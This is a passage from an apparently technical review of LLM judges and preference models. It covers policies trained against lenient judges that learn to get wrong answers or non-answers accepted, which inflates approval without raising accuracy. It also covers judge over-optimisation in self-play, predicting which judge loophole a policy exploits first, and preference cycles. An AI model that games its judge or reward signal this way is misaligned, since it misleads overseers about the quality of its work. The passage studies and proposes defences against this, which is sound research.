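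Zhou proves a general version of this for any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to one shared signal of plausibility, and the data only partly support that assumption. All three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, whereas independent verdicts would have produced about 497 such cases. Even independent judges with these error rates would have passed 47% of wrong answers, so most of the panel's failure came from how lenient each judge had become.

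Using the panel as the training signal raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, without changing accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. A separate judge used only to choose between checkpoints could therefore be fooled as well.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy still shows the judge the policy's answer, but requires it to write down its own answer before comparing the two. The program accepts only an exact match. On a sample of 128 questions, this judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% for a judge that Zhou only told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain.

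The 1.2% is about one answer, since the sample contained only about 90 wrong ones. Firmer evidence comes from a larger test, in which the judge answered all 1,319 test questions without seeing the policy's answers. It accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones, both before and after training. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, answering first also reduced how often it accepted wrong answers, to 3.5%.

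If a judge reaches its own answer independently of the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the questions as a judge, so it should have accepted at most about 7% of wrong answers. The judge that accepted 71.9% must have been influenced by the policy's answer, regardless of its instructions.

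Zhou concludes that the decisive factor is whether the judge commits to an answer first. This is plausible, but the amount of reasoning may matter too. Qwen3-4B got about 20% of the questions right as a policy that could not reason at length, and 93% as a judge that solved them first. In a later experiment with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem had 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge. Holding the amount of reasoning fixed would show how much the order of the steps contributes.

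The remedy also worked when Zhou used it during training, where it kept the policy from learning to mislead the judge. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Writing its own solution before judging does not help a judge that cannot solve the task. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then had a judge pick the best and checked its choice with hidden tests. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, approval of the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate by 38 points, and having the judge write its own solution first reduced this gap to 23 points. With Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, the same step increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

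The remedy also requires a short answer that a program can match exactly. Two good summaries rarely share a sentence, so exact matching fails when the judge writes its own summary first. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria, but leaves this to future work. The evidence from the previous section is discouraging, since reasoning before the verdict made GPT-4o's preference probabilities less accurate on open-ended questions.

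### Three runs out of five

Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, in five runs with different random seeds. In three, approval rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, approval fell slightly, to 60% and 64%. A developer who tried only one of those two seeds might have concluded that the judge was safe.

In the inflated runs, 40% to 44% of answers were cut off at the length limit, up from 14%. With Qwen, the misleading answers had become shorter, so developers cannot rely on growing length as a warning sign. The misleading answers again fooled another model, Qwen3-4B, which accepted 35% of Gemma's wrong answers before training and 62% to 64% after two of the inflated runs, but only 31% after one of the others.

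Zhou also trained Gemma in three runs with a judge that solved each problem before judging the answer, and approval matched accuracy in all three. These results alone would be weak evidence, because if 40% of runs with the ordinary judge avoid inflation, three in a row would do so about 6% of the time. But two of the three runs used seeds that had led to inflation with the ordinary judge. The new judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers also stayed below 1% on the full test set.

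### From single answers to pairs

In these experiments, the judge scored one answer at a time for correctness, and DPO trained the policy on the accepted and rejected answers. None of them trained a policy toward an equilibrium of the preference game, so applying the results to Nash training is an inference, and there are reasons for and against it.

Suppose a pairwise judge applied Zhou's scoring to each answer separately, preferred an accepted answer to a rejected one, and returned one half when both received the same verdict. It would prefer a correct answer to a wrong one with probability one half plus half the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. With the Qwen3-4B figures above, this is 66% before training and 53% after. At 53%, the judge would give the policy almost no incentive to favour correct answers. Self-play win rates would not reveal the problem,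 because they stay at 50% whatever the judge's errors.

A real pairwise judge might do better, because two answers with different numbers cannot both be right, which gives a judge that reads them together a reason to check. But when a policy is right only 20% of the time, both answers are wrong in about 64% of pairs, and the judge will probably prefer the more convincing one.

### Over-optimisation in self-play

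The closest evidence from game-theoretic training comes from Tang and colleagues, whose method, RSPO, adds to SPPO a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They first ran SPPO without the penalty for up to nine rounds instead of the usual three. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval peaked at 29.2% in the third round and then declined. They hypothesise that over-optimisation caused the decline.

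The decline alone does not prove over-optimisation. SPPO divides its prompts into three sets and uses one per round, so longer training presumably has to reuse prompts, which could lower the score on its own. To confirm over-optimisation, researchers would have to show that PairRM's scores kept rising as the other scores fell. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy reduced the decline, which supports the hypothesis, but the penalty might also steady training for other reasons.

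The table compares three methods that trained Mistral-7B against PairRM. Before training, the model won 17.1% of comparisons after adjustment for length, and its answers averaged 1,676 characters.

| Round | DPO: win rate | DPO: length | SPPO: win rate | SPPO: length | RSPO: win rate | RSPO: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 1,723 | 24.8% | 1,855 | 23.2% | 1,763 |
| 2 | 24.2% | 2,028 | 26.9% | 2,019 | 27.9% | 1,992 |
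| 3 | 22.3% | 2,189 | 28.5% | 2,163 | 35.4% | 2,286 |

All three methods produced longer answers in every round. DPO's third round added 161 characters and lowered the win rate, as one would expect if the policy were exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Wu and colleagues, who ran the DPO baseline, report that iterative DPO and IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they optimised for PairRM's score, while SPPO kept improving over its three rounds. Longer runs by Tang and colleagues suggest that SPPO would not have improved further with more rounds.

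RSPO gained the most and produced the longest answers, so its advantage cannot come from holding length down. The version of RSPO used here combines the usual KL penalty, which averages over the trained policy's responses, with a "forward" KL penalty, which averages over the reference policy's. Strengthening the usual penalty raised the win rate and made answers longer, while strengthening the forward one lowered the win rate and made answers shorter. If PairRM does overrate long answers, the usual penalty doesn't correct this, although it may protect against other faults.

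The penalty also made the policy's answers to the same prompt more varied, whereas SPPO's became slightly more alike in each round. The gain over SPPO was smaller with other base models (43.7% against 38.8% for Llama-3-8B, and 51.8% against 50.5% for Gemma-2B). Tang and colleagues chose the type and strength of the penalty separately for each base model and seem to have compared the options on AlpacaEval, so some of the advantage may come from tuning on that benchmark. But RSPO also beat SPPO on other benchmarks and when judged by ArmoRM, a separate reward model.

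Replacing PairRM with a preference model of 8 billion parameters, about 20 times its size, improved RSPO by only 0.44 points. SPPO with the larger judge, but without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, did about as well as RSPO with PairRM. On this benchmark, then, the penalty seems to have helped about as much as the larger judge.

Tang and colleagues explain the benefit with a small game in which each player picks a number. The equilibrium is at −0.2 and 0.6 under the true payoffs, but at 0 and 1 under slightly wrong ones. Without a penalty, self-play moves towards the wrong equilibrium, but a well-chosen penalty stops it near the true one. However, they placed the reference point on the opposite side of the true equilibrium from the wrong one, so a pull towards the reference point was bound to help. If the reference point had been on the same side as the wrong equilibrium,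 the penalty could have kept the policy away from the true one.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they have no equivalent of Zhou's answer key, because other models scored the finished policies. A cleaner design would let a large preference model play the part of the population:

- The large model labels a limited set of comparisons.
- Researchers train a small judge on those labels.
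- A policy trains against the small judge by self-play.
- The large model scores the policy after every round.

If a large judge supplied the labels used to train a small one, over-optimisation against the small judge would appear as a win rate that rises under the small judge and falls under the large one. Munos and colleagues came closest to this test when they scored their policies with both the training judge and PaLM 2, but PaLM 2 had not supplied the training judge's labels.

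### When more selection helps

By contrast, Best-of-Nash, a method from Hosseini and colleagues, improved responses as measured by win rate, despite the judge's errors. It selects among a fixed model's responses instead of training the model. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, its win rate against the dataset's own summaries rose steadily from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64. With 64 samples, it also rose from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2, a dataset about helpfulness, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback.

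Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the responses to produce these win rates. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a draw, which limits position bias but not a shared bias toward certain responses. Each test used only 100 prompts, so sampling error could shift a win rate by up to nine or ten points either way. The gains of about 25 points on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback are too large to be due to chance, but the 10.6-point gain on TL;DR is less certain.

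A more important limitation is that this method puts little pressure on the judge. It can return only responses the model has sampled, so with 64 samples it can make a response at most 64 times as probable as before, whereas training has no such limit. A flawed response that the model writes once in a thousand attempts would appear at most 6.4% of the time, even if the judge always preferred it.

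Even mild selection can do harm, however. In Zhou's coding experiment, the 1.7B judge's approval rate exceeded the programs' true pass rate by 20 points with one program to choose from and by 59 points with 16. The pass rate itself rose only from 27% to 29%. The programs did not get worse, but the judge's growing approval was almost useless as a measure of their quality.

The judge's prompt can matter as much as the amount of selection. On the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate for the programs it chose was 11 points below their true pass rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a more lenient one. If Hosseini and colleagues had scored their policies only with the judge that selected the responses, they could not have told real improvement from this kind of inflation.

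### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 types of response that make no real attempt at a mathematics problem but that some judges accept as correct. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and their seven judges compared its answers with a reference answer.

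They trained the policy with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt (eight here) and rewards each one relative to the others. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each type of response and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates together, then by 256, the number of responses per training step, to get the type's "exposure", the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

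Suppose the policy produces one type of response 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. That type will earn about 6.1 undeserved rewards per step. If a second type appears 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it will earn about 2.3. The policy should exploit the first type sooner, even though the judge is more often wrong about the second.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the type with the highest exposure, as predicted. The judge's error rate alone predicted the right type in 6 of the 12, and the policy's own habits alone did so in 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose two types that exposure and one of the simpler measures ranked differently, and exposure predicted correctly every time. Exposure also predicted the timing, since exploitation of a type with twice the exposure rose sharply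 after about half as many steps.

A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge's developers had trained it further to check answers. This raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also made it much more willing to accept some kinds of non-answer. On hard problems, policies exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The Nash-MD judge could have the same kind of weakness despite its 78% agreement with human raters.

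Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the eight responses, so an accepted response counts for more when the judge rejects most of the others. A wrongly accepted response moved the policy about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. This fits Zhou's finding that approval and accuracy diverge most when the policy is usually wrong, though the mechanism is different.

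Fixing one flaw in a judge did not stop policies from exploiting others. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one type of response. In the two runs where they blocked the previous winner, the policy exploited another type only 10 or 20 steps later than before. They had correctly predicted which type would win in three of the four runs. However, exposure predicts only the first flaw that a policy exploits, and in several runs the policy later switched to a type that the judge accepted more often.

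These runs are weak evidence of how often exploitation happens by itself. The untrained policy produced the 14 types in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of them. The examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six further runs. Without them, the policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Zhou's policies needed no such examples because their judge's weakness was for ordinary wrong answers, which made up about 80% of what the policy wrote.

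The same idea could apply to the preference game, where the judge compares responses. The relevant measure there is how far a type's judged win rate exceeds one half, weighted by how often the policy produces that type. Lyu and colleagues tried a similar adjustment, replacing the judge's acceptance rate for a type with its excess over the average for all responses. The adjusted measure was slightly better than exposure at predicting which types the policy would exploit at all. They did not test pairwise judges, but the measurements would take little compute. Estimating how often the policy produced each type took 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run.

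## How the judge's design fills in missing comparisons

Two judges can fit the same human comparisons equally well and still lead to very different policies, because they can differ on pairs that nobody compared. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, note that the data do not directly constrain a preference model outside the region they cover. The judge's answers there depend on other factors, such as the language model it started from, the formula for its score, or how developers cleaned its training data.

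### One missing comparison

Suppose that raters prefer A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.6, and nobody has compared A with C. The log-odds of each observed preference are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A Bradley-Terry model adds them, so the log-odds of A over C are 0.811 and P(A ≻ C) = 0.69. A then beats both other responses, so the Nash policy always returns it.

A judge without the Bradley-Terry rule can give a different probability that A beats C and fit the raters' choices just as well. If that probability is 0.4, the preferences form a cycle in which every winner has a margin of 0.1, and the policy returns each response a third of the time. If it is 0.3, C's margin over A grows to 0.2. Each response's weight in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the larger margin between A and C raises B's weight to a half and lowers the others to a quarter each.

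| Judge's P(A ≻ C) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Bradley-Terry) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% to 100% | 0% | The rest |
| 0.4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

At exactly 0.5, A and C tie. A rival that always returns B beats C 60% of the time and loses to A 60% of the time, so it gains nothing as long as the policy returns A at least as often as C. Any such mix is an equilibrium. Just above 0.5, the policy always returns A, and just below 0.5, it returns A and C almost equally often. This jump hardly affects win rates, because A and C are nearly tied, but it determines whether users see C about half the time or never.

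Even if everyone ranks the responses consistently, the true share who prefer A to C could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. It is 0.2, for example, if a fifth of people rank the responses A, B, C, two-fifths rank them B, C, A, and two-fifths rank them C, A, B. No default value is safe, either. If the true share is 0.4 and the judge returns 0.69, a rival that always returns C beats the policy 60% of the time. If the true share is 0.69 and the judge returns 0.4, a rival that always returns A beats the policy about 60% of the time. Testing the two judges on more comparisons of A with B and B with C would not distinguish them.

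Any scalar reward model that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, even if it doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, so it cannot represent a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that preferences can come from a reward model if and only if they are transitive.

### The base model and the prompt

A judge takes the text of the responses as input, so it can fill in missing comparisons using patterns from the comparisons it was trained on. If raters favoured detailed answers to other prompts and response A is more detailed than response C, the judge will probably favour A. Where the comparisons give less guidance, the judge depends more on what its base model (the language model it started from) had already learned.

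*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained from different base models with identical data and hyperparameters. The resulting judges still differed systematically in the values they favoured, and the study traces these differences to the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma base models assign to text. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports that they ranked text written by their own base model or its family slightly higher than other reward models did. The training data also affected this preference, but the effect of the base model remained when the researchers separated the judges by training data.

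Both studies tested reward models, but pairwise judges start from the same base models and probably inherit similar biases. In the example, a judge built on Llama and one built on Gemma could therefore disagree on whether A beats C, even if both return 0.6 for the observed pairs. The disagreement alone would not show which judge is closer to human preferences.

The prompt also affects how often a judge's preferences form cycles. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ELSPR* that language-model judges gave more non-transitive verdicts when the prompt let them declare a tie. Trained judges also vary in design. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the design of pairwise judges "highly ad-hoc", since PairRM and the Nash-MD judge use different templates and read the preference from different parts of the network. Changing the base model or the prompt can create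 a cycle, keep it or remove it.

### Making the two orders agree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute position bias in pairwise judges to the network's architecture, which encodes each token's position and lets later tokens use information from earlier ones but not the reverse. They write that shuffling the order of the responses during training helps but leaves the outputs highly asymmetric.

Averaging over both orders forces antisymmetry, but developers must still choose whether to average probabilities or log-odds. In the earlier example, where the judge gives y a 90% chance in first place and 40% in second, averaging the probabilities gives 65% and averaging the log-odds gives 71%. Both methods always produce the same winner, because each puts y above 50% exactly when the two probabilities sum to more than 1. They can still lead to different policies, because the margins in a preference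 cycle determine how much weight the policy gives each response. If these were the judge's figures for C against A in the example cycle, B's share would be 43% with averaged probabilities and 51% with averaged log-odds.

Antisymmetry requires only that a judge's outputs for A against C and for C against A sum to 1, as 0.4 and 0.6 do, so it does not determine the missing comparison. Averaging over both orders therefore may remove a cycle that comes from position bias, but it does not remove one that appears in both orders.

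### Placing responses on a circle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues build antisymmetry into the score. Their General Preference Model (GPM) reads one response at a time, together with the prompt, and returns a list of 2k numbers called an embedding. The model treats the list as k points, each on its own plane. If responses y and y' have embeddings v and w, then:

s(y ≻ y') = λ₁(v₁w₂ − v₂w₁) + λ₂(v₃w₄ − v₄w₃) + … , and P(y ≻ y') = σ(s)

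The weights λ depend on the prompt, so a plane can count for more on some questions than on others. Swapping y and y' reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities sum to 1 without averaging. Comparing 64 responses with each other takes 64 passes through the network, whereas a judge that takes pairs as input needs 2,016, or 4,032 to cover both orders.

With one plane, the model scales every embedding to length 1, so each response is a point on a circle, and the score for y against y' is λ times the sine of the angle from y to y'. A response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. Three responses form a ranking if they are close together and a cycle if they are evenly spaced around the circle. Without the scaling, Bradley-Terry is a special case in which one coordinate is the reward and the other is a constant.

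The circle limits what a one-plane model can return for the missing comparison. With λ = 1, the angles from A to B and from B to C must each have a sine of 0.405, so each is either 24° or 156°. The angle from A to C is then 48°, 180° or 312°, which gives P(A ≻ C) = 0.68, 0.5 or 0.32. All three fit the raters' choices perfectly, but the policy always returns A at 0.68 and returns B 47% of the time at 0.32. Other values of λ give other probabilities, all between 0.31 and 0.69. A one-plane GPM that fits the two observed preferences therefore cannot return 0.2, although people with consistent rankings could produce it.

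With two planes, the model can return any number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that a GPM with enough planes can represent any antisymmetric set of scores, including every possible cycle. This flexibility is useful if the data contain a real cycle, but it means the formula no longer helps fill in a missing pair. The answer depends on where the network places A and C, and it learned that placement mostly from other prompts.

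To test whether GPM can learn cycles, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got 50% to 63%. A Bradley-Terry model ranks responses, so it can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. Three of its four results were close to that maximum of 67%, although the researchers liken its performance to random guessing. The test shows that GPM can reproduce cycles in its training data. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, it does not show whether GPM finds the cycles in people's preferences or adds cycles where people have none.

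GPM also scored higher on average than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, where people had checked the correct verdicts. It scored 82.3% against 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter judge, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter judge. These results are evidence that GPM agrees with people on separate pairs, but not that it agrees with them on cycles or exact probabilities.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they trained policies against these judges. The table shows AlpacaEval results, scored by GPT-4 Turbo, after three rounds of SPPO with Llama-3-8B.

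| Training judge | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2 billion parameters | 42.12% | 40.01% | 2,136 |
| GPM, 2 billion parameters | 45.61% | 36.06% | 2,498 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion parameters | 40.92% | 42.55% | 1,948 |
| GPM, 8 billion parameters | 41.64% | 39.45% | 2,385 |

At both sizes, GPM raised the ordinary win rate but lowered the length-adjusted one. The more flexible judge seems to have led the policy to write longer answers, so the judge's higher accuracy on RewardBench did not clearly produce a better policy.

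Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, got a much better result from GPM with a different training method. The policy trained with their 8-billion-parameter GPM had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5%, and its answers averaged 1,600 characters. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry judge trained on the same data reached 41.9%. Their method calculates a separate training signal for each plane and rescales the signals to the same spread before combining them. It also reduces the weight of any plane that starts to dominate.

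The gain could therefore come from the judge, the rescaling or the monitor. Rescaling also changes the game, because a plane on which the responses barely differ can count as much as one on which they differ a lot. This can make a cycle stronger or weaker than it is in the judge's own probabilities. Umer and colleagues used three planes because more did not help with their training data, and they suggest that the best number depends on the data. The evaluator on AlpacaEval was again GPT-4 Turbo, so the result is a benchmark win and is little evidence of whether the judge filled in missing comparisons as people would.

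### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, criticise GPM because with one plane it cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of the cycle. On the circle, a response beats only those within half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within half a turn. Adding planes helps, but they prove that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which GPM cannot represent a response that beats every member. This could matter a great deal in the game, where the Nash policy should always return such a response.

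Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward to a GPM score:

s(y ≻ y') = [r(y) − r(y')] + [GPM score of y against y']

A response with a high enough reward beats every response in the cycle. The implementation clips rewards to a fixed range, so this works only if the range is wide enough for rewards to outweigh the cyclic scores. Huang and colleagues also show that HRC is itself a GPM with a few extra coordinates, one of which holds the reward. Their criticism therefore applies only to GPMs with too few planes.

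HRC makes the choice about the missing comparison explicit. Each observed preference has log-odds of 0.405. Let t be the part of this that the model attributes to a cycle, leaving 0.405 − t for the ranking. The ranking then puts A ahead of C by two steps, or 0.811 − 2t, while the cycle favours C over A by t. Therefore:

P(A ≻ C) = σ(0.811 − 3t)

If t is 0, the model returns Bradley-Terry's 0.69. If t is 0.27, it returns 0.5, and if t is 0.405, it returns 0.4. The raters' comparisons fit equally well in every case, so the value of t depends on the network and its training settings. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows that, in general, the third comparison reverses only when the ranking part of each step is less than half the cyclic part, so preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle.

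In theory, the split is unique only if the cyclic scores average to zero. Huang and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the embeddings average to zero, but they report that the assumption failed in practice. In one trained model with a single plane, the average embedding was about (0.13, −0.51), roughly half the length of an individual embedding. Some responses then win on average under the part meant to be cyclic, so that part also contains some of the ranking. Treating the two parts as separate measures of quality and conflict could therefore mislead developers.

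Huang and colleagues also change the judge during self-play. In round t, their method multiplies the ranking part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t, with λ = 1 in the main experiments. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, 29% of its full weight in the second, and 42% in the third. They prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the full game as the number of rounds grows, but they compare policies after three rounds, before the cyclic part has reached half its full weight.

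This can change which response the policy learns first. If the judge returns 0.3 for A against C, the exact split of the log-odds puts C first in the ranking part, followed by B and then A. The first round would push the policy towards C, although the full game gives C only a quarter of the weight. Later rounds could correct this, but three rounds may be too few.

The table shows accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, where the judge usually has to pick a valid answer from four.

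| Judge | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, one plane | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| HRC, two planes | 57.12% | 70.67% |

GPM has little or no advantage over Bradley-Terry on this benchmark, and HRC's lead is small. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's results on questions with several equally valid answers, where the Llama version scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53%. All the percentages reported for this category are consistent with a set of 102 questions, so the difference is probably one question. The theory uses the unit-length rule, but removing it from the two-plane Llama version raised that version's average to 71.25%, higher than any judge in the table.

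Huang and colleagues also tested HRC on synthetic data in which several responses form a cycle and another response beats them all. HRC learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a two-plane GPM, and a one-plane GPM failed to learn the cycle. Like the earlier tests on cyclic data, this one shows what the judge can represent when researchers build a cycle into the data.

Policies trained with HRC and the changing weights, using judges built on Gemma-2B, won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 42.1% for GPM and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry with ordinary SPPO. On AlpacaEval, the changing weights raised HRC's length-adjusted win rate from 43.0% to 44.75%. GPT models chose the winners in both tests. The gain on AlpacaEval came from reducing the cyclic part, so it isn't evidence that representing cycles in people's preferences improved the policy.

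### Removing cycles from the training data

Yu and colleagues treat cycles as a sign of poor training data. Their method, ELSPR, cleans the verdicts of a large language model before a smaller judge learns from them. It works as follows:

- The large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compares every pair of responses to a question in both orders. Contradictory verdicts count as a tie.
- A program finds groups of responses in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each response to every other and back again.
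- Within each group that contains more than ties, the program ranks the responses by their number of wins, with a tie for those that have the same number.
- It discards every verdict that conflicts with the new order.

When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response has one win, so ELSPR ranks them as a three-way tie and discards all the verdicts on these pairs. The smaller judge then has to fill in comparisons that had been observed, using its base model and the remaining data, even if the cycle matched people's preferences.

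The program removed the cycles from the training data by deleting about 20% of it. Yu and colleagues then trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on the cleaned verdicts and another on the full set. On new responses, the share that belonged to a non-transitive group, including groups with some ties, was 64.3% for the version trained on the full set and 50.5% for the version trained on the cleaned verdicts. Cleaning the data therefore reduced cycles in the judge but did not eliminate them. Randomly removing 20% of the data had little effect, so the choice of which verdicts to remove mattered.

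Unlike most of the experiments in this section, this one also compared the judges with human ratings. Making the judge much more consistent raised its average agreement with people only from 66.5% to 67.1%, with gains of 0 to 1.2 points across the five training sets. The test had about 650 questions, so the average gain of 0.6 points is about four questions.

The human ratings also cannot show whether the deleted cycles were mistakes, because each question had only two responses and a cycle needs three. Yu and colleagues justify the cleaning partly by noting that human annotators agree with each other only 65.7% of the time. But disagreement between people also produces cycles in a group's preferences, so low agreement is not enough reason to discard the cycles.

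### Judging several criteria separately

A judge can also produce a cycle by combining conflicting criteria, even if no single criterion has a cycle. Suppose the ranking from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. If the judge gives the three criteria equal weight, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two-thirds.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate, so the conflict between people's aims becomes a conflict between criteria. It starts from the Blackwell winner, which extends the Nash policy to several criteria. This policy has the best worst case when an opponent chooses both the rival policy and the criterion. In the example, the Blackwell winner returns each response a third of the time, as the Nash policy for the averaged preferences does. But it is guaranteed to win only a sixth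 of the time, instead of half, because an opponent can always return A and choose accuracy.

An opponent this strong could make every policy look bad, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues penalise the rival for moving away from the reference policy. Their solution, the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner, is the policy π that maximises the following value, averaged over prompts:

V(π) = min over criteria k and rivals π' of [Pₖ(π ≻ π') + β · KL(π' ‖ μ)]

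Pₖ is the win rate on criterion k, μ is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the opponent can also choose the criterion, von Neumann's minimax theorem no longer holds, so the order of play matters and ordinary self-play lacks its usual justification. The penalty makes up for this by giving an exact formula for the best opponent, so the training method, PROSPER, never has to train one. For each prompt, PROSPER finds the criterion on which the policy does worst, then trains the policy to do better on it.

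Taking the worst criterion is more robust to duplicate criteria than averaging. If the checklist in the example included accuracy twice, the averaged preferences would tie A with C and the Nash policy would stop returning B, but the Blackwell winner would not change. However, the judge can be wrong on the worst criterion. PROSPER estimates which criterion is worst by comparing two responses from the policy with two from the reference policy. This gives only four comparisons per criterion, so training will sometimes pick a criterion just because the judge happened to be harsh on it.

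Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on prompts with checklists written by a larger Qwen model. Qwen3-14B compared the responses on each checklist item in both orders, five times. Its verdicts came entirely from the judge model and its prompt, with no human comparisons of these responses. Judging the items separately produced fewer cycles than asking for one overall verdict, but some remained. PROSPER keeps the cycles within each criterion and handles them through the game.

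The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-5 mini as the evaluator. The Arena-Hard figures are adjusted for style and the AlpacaEval figures for length.

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| Trained with one verdict for the whole checklist | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| PROSPER | 46.1% | 37.6% |

Judging the criteria separately helped on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval. PROSPER's policy beat the original model about three-quarters of the time according to the judge used in training, but that is to be expected even if the judge had serious faults. Human judgments were used only in choosing Qwen3-14B, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues picked because it agreed relatively well with their own judgments. The experiments do not test whether people would choose the same worst criterion, or whether their preferences contain the same cycles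 that remain in the judge's.

### Finding the pairs a judge has guessed

Formenti and colleagues offer a way to find missing comparisons instead of relying on a judge's design to fill them in. They train several preference models as judges and measure how much the judges' predictions vary on a new pair of responses. Judges trained on the same data should agree where the data are informative and may disagree elsewhere. One policy writes a response, and a second reads it and writes an alternative that makes the judges disagree as much as possible. The first policy learns to write responses that leave little room for disagreement. Developers can then ask people to compare the pairs on which the judges still disagree.

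Small experiments used a synthetic oracle in place of people. On some pairs of responses, the judges disagreed strongly and their average prediction reversed the oracle's preference. The trained policies produced more of these pairs than the reference policies did. The experiments test the judges against a known standard, but not yet against people.

Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may all give the same wrong answer. This is especially likely if they share a design. Every Bradley-Terry judge that fits the two observed preferences in the example returns 0.69 for A against C, so a group of them would not reveal that nobody has compared this pair. One-plane GPMs with λ = 1 could differ, returning 0.68, 0.5 or 0.32. A group that mixes designs would therefore be more likely to show when a score is a guess. Once developers know which pair to have people compare, about 30 votes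 are enough to tell 0.69 from 0.4 with a 5% chance of error either way, while telling 0.5 from 0.4 takes more than 250.

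## Is the repair of incoherent preferences avoided or moved to the judge?

Two judges can fit the same human comparisons while only one of them produces a preference cycle among three responses, and the trained policy depends on which judge is used. Even with game-theoretic training, whoever builds the judge may therefore have to repair incoherent preferences.

The choice of repair matters because reasonable repairs can give different answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 70% prefer Y to Z, and 55% prefer Z to X. Ignoring the narrowest majority leaves the ranking X, Y, Z, so the policy would always return X. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks responses by average win rate, which puts Y first at 55%. The game's equilibrium returns X 57% of the time, Z 29%, and Y, the reward model's top choice, only 14%.

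### The argument in steps

The case for saying that the choice has moved to the judge goes as follows:

1. People's pooled preferences can contain cycles, and there are several reasonable ways to turn a cycle into a policy.
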